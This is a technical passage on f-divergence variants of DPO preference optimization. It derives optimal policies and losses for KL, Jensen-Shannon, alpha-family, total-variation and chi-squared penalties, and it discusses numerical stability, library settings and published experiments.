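The first row doesn't require an infinite slope at zero because the formula can set a response's probability to zero. Among the common divergences, only total variation fails the invertibility condition. Chi-squared meets it, since its derivative, 2(u − 1), has an inverse. Chi-squared fails only the infinite-slope condition, because its slope at zero is −2.

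## Divergences that pass: forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha family

Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and much of the alpha family meet the infinite-slope condition. Their derivatives are also continuous and strictly increasing, so we can compute the optimal policy from a reward and recover the reward from the policy. They differ in how sharply a response's probability changes with its reward, which affects both the optimal policy and the numerical stability of the losses.

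To compare these divergences fairly, we need β f″(1) to be the same for each, so that the penalties are equally strong near the reference policy. For both KL divergences and the alpha family as written below, f″(1) is 1. For Jensen-Shannon it is 1/2, so Jensen-Shannon with β = 1 matches the others with β = 0.5.

### Forward KL

The generator, its derivative and the inverse of the derivative are

f(u) = −log u,  f′(u) = −1/u,  (f′)⁻¹(s) = −1/s for s < 0

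Putting s = (r − λ)/β into the inverse gives the optimal policy:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) β / (λ − r(y))

Here λ must exceed the highest reward. In the three-response case, with rewards (0, 1.6, 2) and β = 0.5, λ is 2.162 and the policy is (0.116, 0.267, 0.617). Solving for the reward gives r = λ − β/u, which recovers the original rewards, as the table shows.

| Response | π_ref | π\* | u | −β/u | λ − β/u |
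|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.231 | −2.162 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.890 | −0.562 | 1.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.617 | 3.087 | −0.162 | 2 |

The loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( β/u_l − β/u_w )

As the reward drops further below λ, the density ratio falls in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL. With β = 0.5, a response whose reward is 10 below λ keeps 5% of its reference probability under forward KL and about two billionths under reverse KL, where λ = β log Z. People often call forward KL "mass-covering" because of this slower decay, which also leaves more probability on bad responses. The first response, which has the lowest reward, gets 11.6% of the probability under forward KL and 2.7% under reverse KL.

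At the top of the reward range, the density ratio rises faster with reward under forward KL than under reverse KL. The third response's reward is 0.4 above the second's, and its density ratio is 3.5 times the second's under forward KL, compared with 2.2 times under reverse KL.

### Jensen-Shannon

The corresponding formulas are

f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)

f′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)),  (f′)⁻¹(s) = exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)) for s < log 2

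and the optimal policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)),  with s = (r(y) − λ)/β

Now λ must exceed r_max − β log 2. Labbi and colleagues give exp(2s)/(2 − exp(2s)) for the same generator, but the factor of two in the exponents is correct only if the generator is multiplied by 1/2.

With β = 0.5, λ is 1.762 and the optimal policy is (0.007, 0.170, 0.823). Matching the strength of the KL penalties requires β = 1, which gives λ = 1.582 and a much less extreme policy.

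| Penalty | β | β f″(1) | Optimal policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.027, 0.392, 0.581) | 1.79 |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.116, 0.267, 0.617) | 1.66 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.007, 0.170, 0.823) | 1.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 | 0.5 | (0.057, 0.311, 0.632) | 1.76 |

At equal regularization strength, Jensen-Shannon leaves the worst response about twice as much probability as reverse KL, and half as much as forward KL. Comparing them at equal β, which does not equalize strength, makes Jensen-Shannon appear to suppress that response more than reverse KL does.

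The reward is β log(2u/(1 + u)) + λ. Since the factor of two cancels between the responses, the loss is

−log σ( β log[u_w/(1 + u_w)] − β log[u_l/(1 + u_l)] )

When u is small, f′(u) is close to log u + log 2, the reverse KL derivative apart from a constant. When u is large, f′(u) is close to log 2 − 1/u, the forward KL derivative apart from a constant. Jensen-Shannon therefore resembles reverse KL for responses that training has made much less likely and forward KL for those it has made much more likely.

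### The alpha family

Wang and colleagues also consider a family of generators with a parameter α:

f(u) = ( u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α ) / ( α(α − 1) )

f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α,  f″(u) = u^(−α−1)

At α = 0 and α = 1, the formula for f divides by zero, so we take limits. As α approaches 0, f′(u) approaches log u, which gives reverse KL. At α = 1, f′(u) = 1 − 1/u, which gives forward KL. These derivatives differ from the earlier ones by constants, which change λ but not the policy. Since f″(1) = 1 for every α, we can compare members of the family at the same β.

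The inverse, the policy and the loss are

(f′)⁻¹(s) = (1 − αs)^(−1/α)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) ( 1 − α(r(y) − λ)/β )^(−1/α)

−log σ( (β/α)( u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α) ) )

For positive α, the inverse exists for s below 1/α. As α tends to 0, the inverse approaches exp(s), and the policy approaches the familiar exponential formula.

#### Which values of α pass

If α is positive, u^(−α) grows without limit as u falls to zero, so f′(u) tends to −∞. At α = 0, log u also tends to −∞. If α is negative, u^(−α) falls to zero with u, so f′(0) = 1/α, which is finite. By the condition of Pipano and colleagues, the family gives an f-DPO loss exactly when α ≥ 0.

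Wang and colleagues give the range as 0 < α < 1 and list the two KL divergences separately, as the endpoints. Their theorem also holds for α > 1.

As u grows, u^(−α) vanishes for positive α, and f′(u) approaches 1/α. For α = 0 or below, f′(u) has no upper limit. Reverse KL is thus the only member of the family whose derivative is unbounded at both ends. With infinitely many responses, a finite upper limit can leave the problem without an optimal policy. It also means that raising a response's probability above its reference value can add at most β/α to its implied reward.

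The table gives the solution to the three-response case for several values of α, all with β = 0.5.

| α | Divergence | f′(0) | f′(∞) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Half of Pearson chi-squared | −1 | +∞ | (0, 0.504, 0.496) |
| −1/2 | The earlier example with f′(u) = 2√u − 2 | −2 | +∞ | (0, 0.462, 0.538) |
| 0 | Reverse KL | −∞ | +∞ | (0.027, 0.392, 0.581) |
| 1/2 | Twice squared Hellinger | −∞ | 2 | (0.075, 0.317, 0.608) |
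| 1 | Forward KL | −∞ | 1 | (0.116, 0.267, 0.617) |
| 2 | Half of Neyman chi-squared | −∞ | 1/2 | (0.176, 0.229, 0.595) |

The chi-squared divergence, whose full name is Pearson chi-squared, fails because its slope at zero is finite. Swapping the two policies in any member of the alpha family changes α to 1 − α. This turns Pearson chi-squared into Neyman chi-squared, which averages ((π − π_ref)/π)² under π and passes. The swap leaves squared Hellinger unchanged because its α is 1/2.

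As α rises from 0 to 2, the worst response gains about 15 percentage points of probability, the second-best loses about 16, and the best barely changes. A larger α therefore gives low-reward responses more probability, which in this example comes mostly from the second-best response.

The penalty for dropping a response entirely is finite when α is below 1 and infinite otherwise, but that doesn't affect which values pass.

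#### Different numberings of α

Papers define α differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns α = 0 to forward KL and α = 1 to reverse KL, the opposite of Wang and colleagues. Labbi and colleagues use the name Tsallis divergence and write the generator with u^α instead of u^(1−α), so their α is 1 minus the one used here. They exclude α > 1 because the generator's slope at zero is finite, which corresponds to excluding α < 0 in this report's notation.

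Han and colleagues use u^(1−α), as Wang and colleagues do, but call the limit at 0 KL and the limit at 1 reverse KL. Their values of α match the table above, and only the names are swapped. The safest way to tell which numbering a paper uses is to check the power of u in the generator. α = 0.5 means squared Hellinger in both numberings, but α = 0.3 in one is α = 0.7 in the other.

### Computing the losses from log-probabilities

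A language model assigns a log-probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens. Training code computes log u by subtracting the reference model's sum from the trained model's. The DPO loss uses log u directly, while the other losses first apply a function to it.

| Divergence | f′ computed from log u | Change in f′ per unit of log u |
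|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log 2 + log σ(log u) | 1/(1 + u) |
| Alpha family, α > 0 | (1 − exp(−α log u))/α | u^(−α) |
| Forward KL | −exp(−log u) | 1/u |

The number in the last column determines how strongly training pushes on each response. The gradient of the loss with respect to a response's log-probability has magnitude β times this number, times the probability the model currently gives the wrong choice.

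Forward KL can cause numerical overflow when a response becomes much less likely than under the reference. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 300-token response by about 26%, each token contributes −0.3 to log u, for a total of −90, and the loss has to compute exp(90), about 10³⁹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can only store numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the calculation overflows once log u falls below about −88.7. In the common 16-bit format with a five-bit exponent, it overflows below about −11.1.

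If only the rejected response overflows, the loss is zero, but the gradient involves zero times infinity, which evaluates to "not a number" (NaN). If both responses overflow, the loss itself is infinity minus infinity, which is also NaN. Unless the code catches these values, the next update can spread them through the model's weights.

The loss becomes hard to train on well before it overflows. With β = 0.1, if the preferred response has a log u of −5, the forward KL gradient on its log-probability can be almost 15, while the DPO gradient never exceeds 0.1. One such pair can dominate a batch even if the code limits the overall update size. Capping the exponent prevents overflow, but a hard cap also sets the gradient to zero beyond it. This does little harm when a rejected response is already far below its reference probability, but for a preferred response it removes the gradient that would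 raise its probability when an increase is most needed.

The alpha family with α between 0 and 1 has a milder version of the same problem. At α = 0.5, 32-bit arithmetic overflows when log u falls below about −177.

Jensen-Shannon avoids overflow if the code uses a standard stable routine for log σ. Its weakness is that f′ flattens as u grows. The change in f′ per unit of log u is 0.0067 at log u = 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at log u = 20. Once the preferred response's probability is well above its reference value, the loss has almost no gradient for raising it further, and nearly all the remaining gradient lowers the rejected response's probability. Forward KL has the same limitation.

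Large log-ratios occur in practice. In a forum thread titled *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reports logged rewards of about +15 for preferred responses and −35 for rejected ones. If β was 0.1, a common default, these correspond to log-ratios of 150 and −350. Those values would make the forward KL loss overflow, and under Jensen-Shannon the gradient on the preferred response would round to zero. Training with one of those losses from the start might never reach such values, since both stop rewarding movement in some direction much earlier than DPO does.

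Dividing log u by the number of tokens would keep the exponents small, but the resulting policy would no longer be optimal under the f-divergence penalty, because the loss is derived using the probability of the whole response.

#### What TRL offers

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. As of August 2026, its documentation page *DPO Trainer* lists four divergence settings: reverse KL (the default), forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha family. The alpha setting uses u^(−α), as Wang and colleagues do, with α = 0.5 by default. There is no setting for total variation or chi-squared.

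TRL rejects the three non-default settings for any loss that its documentation says has "no valid f-divergence generalization". It accepts them for losses built on the difference between the two responses' rewards, such as the DPO, hinge and IPO losses. We should expect this restriction, since λ(x) cancels only when one reward is subtracted from the other.

The default β is 0.1 for every divergence. Switching from reverse KL to Jensen-Shannon without changing β therefore halves the penalty near the reference. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also pairs Jensen-Shannon with β = 0.1 in its recipe for reproducing f-DPO.

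The documentation defines the logged rewards as β log u. For the other divergences, the reward implied by the loss is β f′(u), so the logged margins would be on the wrong scale. The logged accuracy would still be right, because log and f′ are both increasing and therefore rank the two responses in the same order.

### The experiments of 2023

Wang and colleagues tested these losses on film reviews, conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a general chat benchmark. The models were small and the results are now mainly of historical interest, but much of the practical advice about which divergence to choose still comes from these experiments.

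#### Film reviews

In the first test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, to write positive film reviews, using a separate sentiment classifier to supply the reward. They compared f-DPO at β = 0.1 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

They used two versions of PPO. The usual version subtracts the penalty from the reward of each sampled response. This worked badly for every divergence except reverse KL, because the penalties on individual samples vary so much. For a response that the policy has made 1,000 times less likely than the reference does, the penalty before multiplying by β is −6.9 under reverse KL, 686 under Jensen-Shannon and 6,908 under forward KL. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, and numbers like these are hard to predict. The other version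 keeps the penalty out of the reward and adds it to the loss as a separate term. (The printed formula for this version has the two policies in the opposite order from the main objective, which would swap the two KL divergences if taken literally.)

Adding the penalty to the loss improved PPO for Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and the alpha family. But f-DPO reached a higher reward than either version of PPO for a given divergence from the reference, even though PPO had access to the classifier's scores during training. Among the f-DPO models, reverse KL produced the least varied text and forward KL the most.

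#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The next test used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much these responses overlap, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

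The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the value of log u for the rejected response at which the loss implies an 88% preference probability. It assumes that β = 0.1 and that the preferred response is still at its reference probability.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | log u of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 | −20.0 |
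| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 | −20.7 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 | −6.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 | −4.8 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 | −3.9 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 | −3.0 |

Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher implied reward, so random guessing would score 50%. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen-Shannon by one pair, 172 to 171. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so forward KL did not clearly beat guessing, and the ordering of the three alpha values could easily be due to chance.

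The gap between the first two rows and the other four is much larger than that. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off between alignment and diversity, set by the choice of divergence. The last column suggests another explanation. At the same β, the forward KL loss predicts an 88% preference once the rejected response is 21 times less likely than before. For the same preference, DPO requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20, a factor of nearly 500 million. A model trained with forward KL can therefore satisfy the loss on its training pairs while barely moving from the reference. It would probably keep most of the reference's diversity and learn little about which responses people prefer.

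The equal values of f″(1) don't rule this out, because they make the penalties equal only for small changes. To separate the two explanations, we would need to vary β for each divergence and compare diversity at the same accuracy. If reverse KL with a larger β matched forward KL in both accuracy and diversity, the choice between them would matter much less than it appears to from the table.

Jensen-Shannon's small advantage in diversity over reverse KL is also uncertain. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the setting used for the results above, it did slightly better on entropy, self-BLEU and distinct-2. At temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, its responses overlapped with one another slightly more than those from reverse KL did, and at 1.4 a smaller share of its word pairs were distinct (0.644 compared with 0.657).

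#### Chat quality and calibration

Wang and colleagues then compared the models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The f-DPO models did about as well as PPO models trained with the same divergences, and sometimes much better. Among the f-DPO models, GPT-4 rated Jensen-Shannon above reverse KL, although reverse KL had been more accurate on the HH data. It also rated Jensen-Shannon above the alpha family, and the alpha family slightly above forward KL.

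These comparisons were between weak models. In one example, the Jensen-Shannon model, asked about the central dogma of molecular biology, repeated the same sentence about ribosomes until its answer was cut off. It still won because the PPO model's answer was less accurate. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) says the evidence that Jensen-Shannon gives a better trade-off comes from "small-scale experiments". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting with reverse KL but says Jensen-Shannon is often the best choice for general alignment, which is a stronger claim than these results can support.

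The final test concerned calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence between two models bounds the difference in their expected calibration errors. For KL, the bound is the average over prompts of 2√(2 KL). Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once the KL divergence on a typical prompt is above 1/8. The reverse KL optimum in the three-response case has a divergence of 0.65.

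In their experiments on the HH data, calibration worsened as training continued, but less so with a larger β. This fits the idea that staying near the reference policy preserves calibration, though the bound is too loose to explain the result.

### Later evidence

A small independent project, *slic hf*, tried to reproduce the film-review results with GPT-2. It generated six continuations per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built 3,600 preference pairs from the best and worst. It used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the DPO and hinge losses, but 0.00001 for Jensen-Shannon and forward KL. A lower rate makes sense for forward KL, whose gradients can be very large. The lower rate is harder to explain for Jensen-Shannon, since at equal β its gradients on log-probabilities have the same upper limit as DPO's. Because the learning rates differ, it is hard to attribute any difference in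 results to the divergence alone.

Much of the later work uses these divergences as training objectives rather than as the regularizer. Han and colleagues got their best results by using the alpha family to measure the distance between the model and a target policy. That target is the optimum under the usual KL penalty, so their result doesn't show that an alpha penalty would be better. *APO* (2025) also uses the alpha family as a training objective.

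#### Text-to-image models

*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same losses to image generators. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in a series of steps, so the density ratio compares the trained and reference models' probabilities for the whole series. The derivation and the conditions on f are otherwise the same as those of Wang and colleagues.

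Sun and colleagues also compare the size of each loss's gradient on u_w, for the preferred image in a pair, with its size on u_l, for the rejected one. The ratio of the first to the second is f″(u_w)/f″(u_l). If the preferred image has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, this ratio is 1/4 under reverse KL, 1/8 under Jensen-Shannon and 1/16 under forward KL. They conclude that forward KL lowers the probability of rejected images most sharply.

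Part of this imbalance comes from measuring in density ratios. Training acts on log-probabilities, and measured that way the ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. DPO pushes equally hard on both images, while the other two losses push harder on the rejected one. The ordering Sun and colleagues found is the same under both measures.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with each divergence and tested on 400 prompts. Four automatic scores estimated how much people would like the images, and two others measured how well the images matched the prompts.

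| Model | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS-v2 | Text match (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.648 | 0.173 | 20.908 | 26.933 | 0.352 |
| Reverse KL | 5.812 | 0.619 | 21.621 | 27.801 | 0.363 |
| Forward KL | 5.844 | 0.551 | 21.552 | 27.822 | 0.362 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 5.884 | 0.631 | 21.635 | 27.850 | 0.361 |

Jensen-Shannon had the highest average on all four measures of human preference, and reverse KL had the highest on both measures of text match. Sun and colleagues conclude that the divergence significantly affects human preference scores and recommend Jensen-Shannon. But its lead over reverse KL on ImageReward is 0.012, while the standard error of each average is about 0.047. Only the difference in aesthetics, 0.072, is large compared with the variation across prompts. It is about two standard errors if we treat the two sets of images as independent. Comparing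 the models prompt by prompt could be more precise, since they all received the same prompts. Training with any of the three divergences raised ImageReward by at least 0.37, far more than the choice of divergence changed it.

Diversity in images didn't follow the pattern in text, where forward KL gave the most varied outputs in the 2023 experiments. The average similarity between generated images (higher means less diverse) was 0.805 before training. It rose to 0.8448 under both reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon and to 0.8454 under forward KL, though the differences among the three are negligible.

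## Total variation and chi-squared: divergences that fail, and how chi-squared is repaired

Total variation and chi-squared both have a finite slope at zero, so neither gives a DPO-style loss that works for every reward. Total variation also has a jump in f′ at u = 1, so responses with different rewards can have the same ratio u, even among those that keep nonzero probability. Adding a reverse KL term is enough to repair chi-squared. Pure chi-squared remains usable when the reward is known and we only need to sample from the optimal policy.

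### Total variation

The generator is half the absolute value of u − 1, so the divergence is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Any policy takes some total probability m away from certain responses and gives the same total to others. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2015) likewise separates the change into a positive and a negative part of equal size. The total variation is therefore m, and the penalty is βm regardless of which responses lose or gain probability.

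Moving one unit of probability thus costs β, and the best place to put it is the response with the highest reward. The move pays if the reward rises by more than β. The optimal policy follows directly:

- A response whose reward is more than β below the best loses all its probability.
- A response within β of the best keeps exactly its reference probability.
- The best response receives everything that the others lose.

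In the three-response case, with rewards (0, 1.6, 2) and β = 0.5, the cut-off is 1.5. The first response falls below it and the second does not, so the optimal policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7). We can't recover the first or second reward from this policy. It stays the same for any first reward below 1.5 and any second reward between 1.5 and 2, even though the chance that an annotator prefers the third response to the second varies from 50% to 62% over that second range.

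The f-DPO formula is a poor approximation for total variation. Since f′ is −1/2 below u = 1 and +1/2 above it, the implied reward gap is always β between two responses on opposite sides of u = 1, and zero between two on the same side. With β = 0.5, the loss can express only three preference probabilities, 38%, 50% and 62%, except at the kink. The loss is also flat between the jumps, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow there.

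The same solution appears in control theory. *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2014) looks for controls that hold up when the true probabilities may differ from the assumed ones by a limited total variation. The inner problem maximizes an average payoff under that limit. The paper calls its solution "water-filling", which takes probability from the worst outcomes first, then from the next worst, until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.6 in the three-response case, water-filling moves 0.5 from the first response and 0.1 from the second to the third, which gives (0, 0.2, 0.8). With a penalty instead of a limit, the optimal policy almost never removes only part of a response's probability. It is (0, 0, 1) for β below 0.4, (0, 0.3, 0.7) for β between 0.4 and 2, and the reference policy for β above 2. The policy (0, 0.2, 0.8) is optimal only at β = 0.4,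 where it ties with many others.

#### Smoothing the kink

We can remove the jump by rounding off the corner of the generator, for example with

f(u) = ½ ( √((u − 1)² + 0.01) − 0.1 )

f′(u) = ½ (u − 1) / √((u − 1)² + 0.01)

This derivative is continuous and strictly increasing. In the three-response case, the optimal policy becomes (0, 0.277, 0.723), and the second response's probability now depends on its reward. The f′ formula correctly gives a reward gap of 0.4 between the third and second responses. But the derivative's value at zero is still finite, about −0.498, so the policy still drops the first response. For the reward gap between the second and first responses, the formula gives 0.10 instead of the correct 1.6.

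Adding reverse KL without smoothing keeps every response in use but leaves the jump, as in an earlier example. Total variation needs both changes to yield a usable loss, and together they leave little of its distinctive behavior.

### Chi-squared

Here we use the generator f(u) = ½(u − 1)², whose f″(1) is 1, as it is for reverse KL. Its derivative is u − 1, with inverse 1 + s and a slope at zero of −1, so the optimal policy is

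π\*(y) = π_ref(y) max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β )

The density ratio increases linearly with the reward, except where the linear expression would be negative, where the ratio is zero. Latham and Moharrami give the same formula with 2β in place of β, because they use (u − 1)² instead of (u − 1)²/2.

In the three-response case, suppose the policy keeps only the second and third responses. Their probabilities must sum to one:

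0.3 (1 + (1.6 − λ)/0.5) + 0.2 (1 + (2 − λ)/0.5) = 1

This gives λ = 1.26 and density ratios of 1.68 and 2.48 for the second and third responses. The first response's ratio would be negative, 1 + (0 − 1.26)/0.5 = −1.52, so dropping it was right. The optimal policy is (0, 0.504, 0.496).

The f′ formula gives a reward gap of 0.5 × (0.68 + 1) = 0.84 between the second and first responses. The true gap is 1.6, and the missing 0.76 is the non-negativity multiplier ν of the first response. The formula therefore predicts that annotators choose the second response over the first 70% of the time, but they do so 83% of the time.

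*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) works through a smaller case with two equally likely actions, rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and a penalty coefficient of 0.1 (β = 10 in the paper, which divides the penalty by β). The optimal policy always takes the first action. Its net reward is 1.05, which is the reward of 1.1 minus a penalty of 0.05 for deviating from the reference. The density ratios are 2 and 0, so the f′ formula gives a reward gap of 0.2 instead of the actual 0.3, and the multiplier accounts for the remaining 0.1.

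#### When the formula still holds

If no response drops out, λ is the average reward under the reference policy, as noted earlier. The lowest density ratio is then 1 + (r_min − λ)/β, which is positive when

β > E_ref[r] − r_min

where E_ref denotes an average under the reference policy. For the three-response case this means β above 0.88, twice the earlier figure of 0.44 because of the ½ in the generator. At β = 1, for instance, the optimal policy is (0.06, 0.516, 0.424), and the f′ formula recovers all the reward gaps.

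A large β limits how much training can achieve. With every response kept, the expected reward under the optimal policy is

E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r)/β

so the improvement over the reference is always less than the variance of the reward divided by E_ref[r] − r_min. In the example this hardly matters: β just above 0.88 gives an expected reward of 1.78, against 1.80 at β = 0.5. A language model, however, can produce complete nonsense with some tiny probability. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the worst possible response is 10 below the average, β must exceed 10 and the improvement can't reach 0.1. Anyone who wants a useful amount of optimization from chi-squared has to accept that the optimal policy will drop responses.

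#### Using the loss anyway

We can still minimize −log σ(βu_w − βu_l), the loss that f′(u) = u − 1 would give. Fitting the preferences in the three-response case exactly would require u₂ to exceed u₁ by 3.2 and u₃ to exceed u₂ by 0.8. Since the density ratios must average one under the reference, u₁ would have to be −0.76, so no policy fits them exactly. If the data compare every pair equally often, the policy with the lowest loss is about (0, 0.497, 0.503), very close to the optimal one.

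The closeness is partly luck, because the policy with the lowest loss is a compromise between preferences it can't satisfy all at once, and that compromise depends on which pairs the annotators happened to compare. Under reverse KL, with enough data, the relative frequency of the comparisons doesn't affect the resulting policy, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

### Adding reverse KL

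Huang and colleagues wanted chi-squared for its resistance to over-optimization, and they ran into exactly this failure. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), uses the sum of chi-squared and reverse KL:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u,  f′(u) = u + log u

The logarithm sends the slope at zero to −∞, which by the condition of Pipano and colleagues is all the derivation of the loss requires. The loss is

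−log σ( β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l) )

and differs from DPO's only in the extra u beside each log u.

To find the optimal policy, we have to solve u + log u = z, where z = (r − λ)/β. Taking exponentials of both sides gives u exp(u) = exp(z). The Lambert function W₀ is defined as the solution of this kind of equation: for positive y, W₀(y) is the number w for which w exp(w) = y. Therefore

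π\*(y) = π_ref(y) W₀( exp( (r(y) − λ)/β ) )

In the three-response case with β = 0.5, λ is 0.600 and the policy is (0.119, 0.467, 0.414). The first response keeps a density ratio of 0.24, and the f′ formula now gives all the gaps correctly.

The two penalties add up, so f″(1) is 2, and the combined penalty at β = 0.5 is twice as strong near the reference as either part alone. The table includes a run at β = 0.25 for a fair comparison.

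| Penalty | β | β f″(1) | Optimal policy | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.027, 0.392, 0.581) | 2.91 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.504, 0.496) | 2.48 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.5 | (0.006, 0.467, 0.527) | 2.63 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.5 | 1 | (0.119, 0.467, 0.414) | 2.07 |

At equal strength, the combined penalty gives the worst response less probability than reverse KL does, and it raises the probability of the best response less. For small u, the logarithm dominates f′, so the policy behaves as it does under reverse KL. For large u, the linear term dominates, so the density ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially.

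#### Bounds on the density ratio

Suppose the rewards for a prompt lie between 0 and R. Density ratios average one under the reference, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its value of u + log u is at most 1. The values for any two responses differ by at most R/β, so no response can have u + log u above 1 + R/β. When u is above 1 its logarithm is positive, so u itself is also below this limit. The same argument starting from a response with a ratio of at least 1 gives the lower bound:

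exp(−R/β) ≤ u ≤ 1 + R/β

Huang and colleagues state these bounds up to constant factors and compare them with reverse KL's upper bound of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, χPO's optimal policy can make a response at most 21 times as likely as the reference does, while the optimal policy under reverse KL can make it up to 485 million times as likely.

#### How little KL is enough

The chi-squared part limits how far a response's probability can rise, and the reverse KL part only has to keep every probability above zero. Huang and colleagues prove that their guarantee stays the same if we multiply the KL part by any γ in (0, 1], which changes u + log u to u + γ log u.

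With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the three-response policy is nearly the pure chi-squared one, and the first response keeps a probability of about one in four million. Its log u is −14.5. Multiplied by βγ, this contributes −0.73 to its implied reward, close to the −0.76 missing from the chi-squared formula. As γ shrinks further, −βγ log u approaches ν. The KL term therefore preserves information about how far an unwanted response's reward lies below the cut-off, in the logarithm of a tiny probability. Pure chi-squared loses this information when it sets the probability to zero.

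Any positive γ works in exact arithmetic. But when γ is very small, training has to push some log-probabilities extremely low to minimize the loss, so γ = 1 is more practical.

#### Clipping

The term u in the loss can become very large. Huang and colleagues therefore clip the implied reward gap of each pair to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is the assumed maximum reward. The optimal policy's gap always lies within this range, because the true rewards differ by at most R. Once a pair reaches the limit, it stops contributing to the gradient.

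Clipping the final gap prevents the model from lowering the loss with density ratios that no plausible reward could justify. However, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by more than 2R also gets no gradient, a drawback the paper does not discuss. Clipping the gap does not prevent the kind of overflow described for forward KL, which here occurs when a response becomes much more likely, so an implementation should also cap the exponent.

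### Why chi-squared limits over-optimization

A reward model fitted to responses from the reference policy is accurate on average for those responses. What matters after training is its accuracy on the responses that the new policy produces. Let Δ(y) be the size of the error for response y, and let ε² be the average of Δ² under the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π[Δ] = E_ref[u Δ] ≤ √( E_ref[u²] ) × ε

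The average of u² under the reference equals the average of u under π, which Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, C. This coefficient equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so the divergence bounds how much the reward error can grow when we change the policy.

KL has no such property. If a policy always gives one response whose reference probability is one in a million, the error can be 1,000 times ε. The policy's KL divergence is only 13.8, while its chi-squared divergence is about 500,000. A β large enough for the KL penalty to guard against such a response would also prevent ordinary improvements.

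#### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the true expected reward. They compare the trained policy with any other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C. Up to a constant factor, the trained policy falls short of it by at most

√(C ε²) + β C + ε²/β

with high probability, where ε² is now proportional to V² exp(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and V is a limit on the implied reward gaps.

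The first of the three terms is the reward error on the comparison policy. The second is the bias that arises because the penalty discourages even good departures from the reference. The third is the damage from over-optimization, which stays small because the trained policy is optimal for its own implied reward, by the earlier tangent-line argument. A policy that exploits an overestimated reward also incurs a chi-squared penalty, which grows faster than the possible error. Choosing β near ε/√C balances the last two terms and leaves a shortfall of order √(C ε²).

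The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how well the reference covers the policy we want to match. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if we would never use it.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy.
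- The model can represent the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty.
- No policy that the model can represent implies a reward gap larger than V.

Many public preference datasets violate the second assumption, since their responses come from other models. Clipping is meant to approximate the last assumption. The factor exp(4R) comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, annotators almost always agree when one response is much better than another, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. With R = 2, as in the running example, this factor alone is about 3,000. The bound shows how the required data grow with coverage, but it is far too loose to use for deciding how many pairs to collect.

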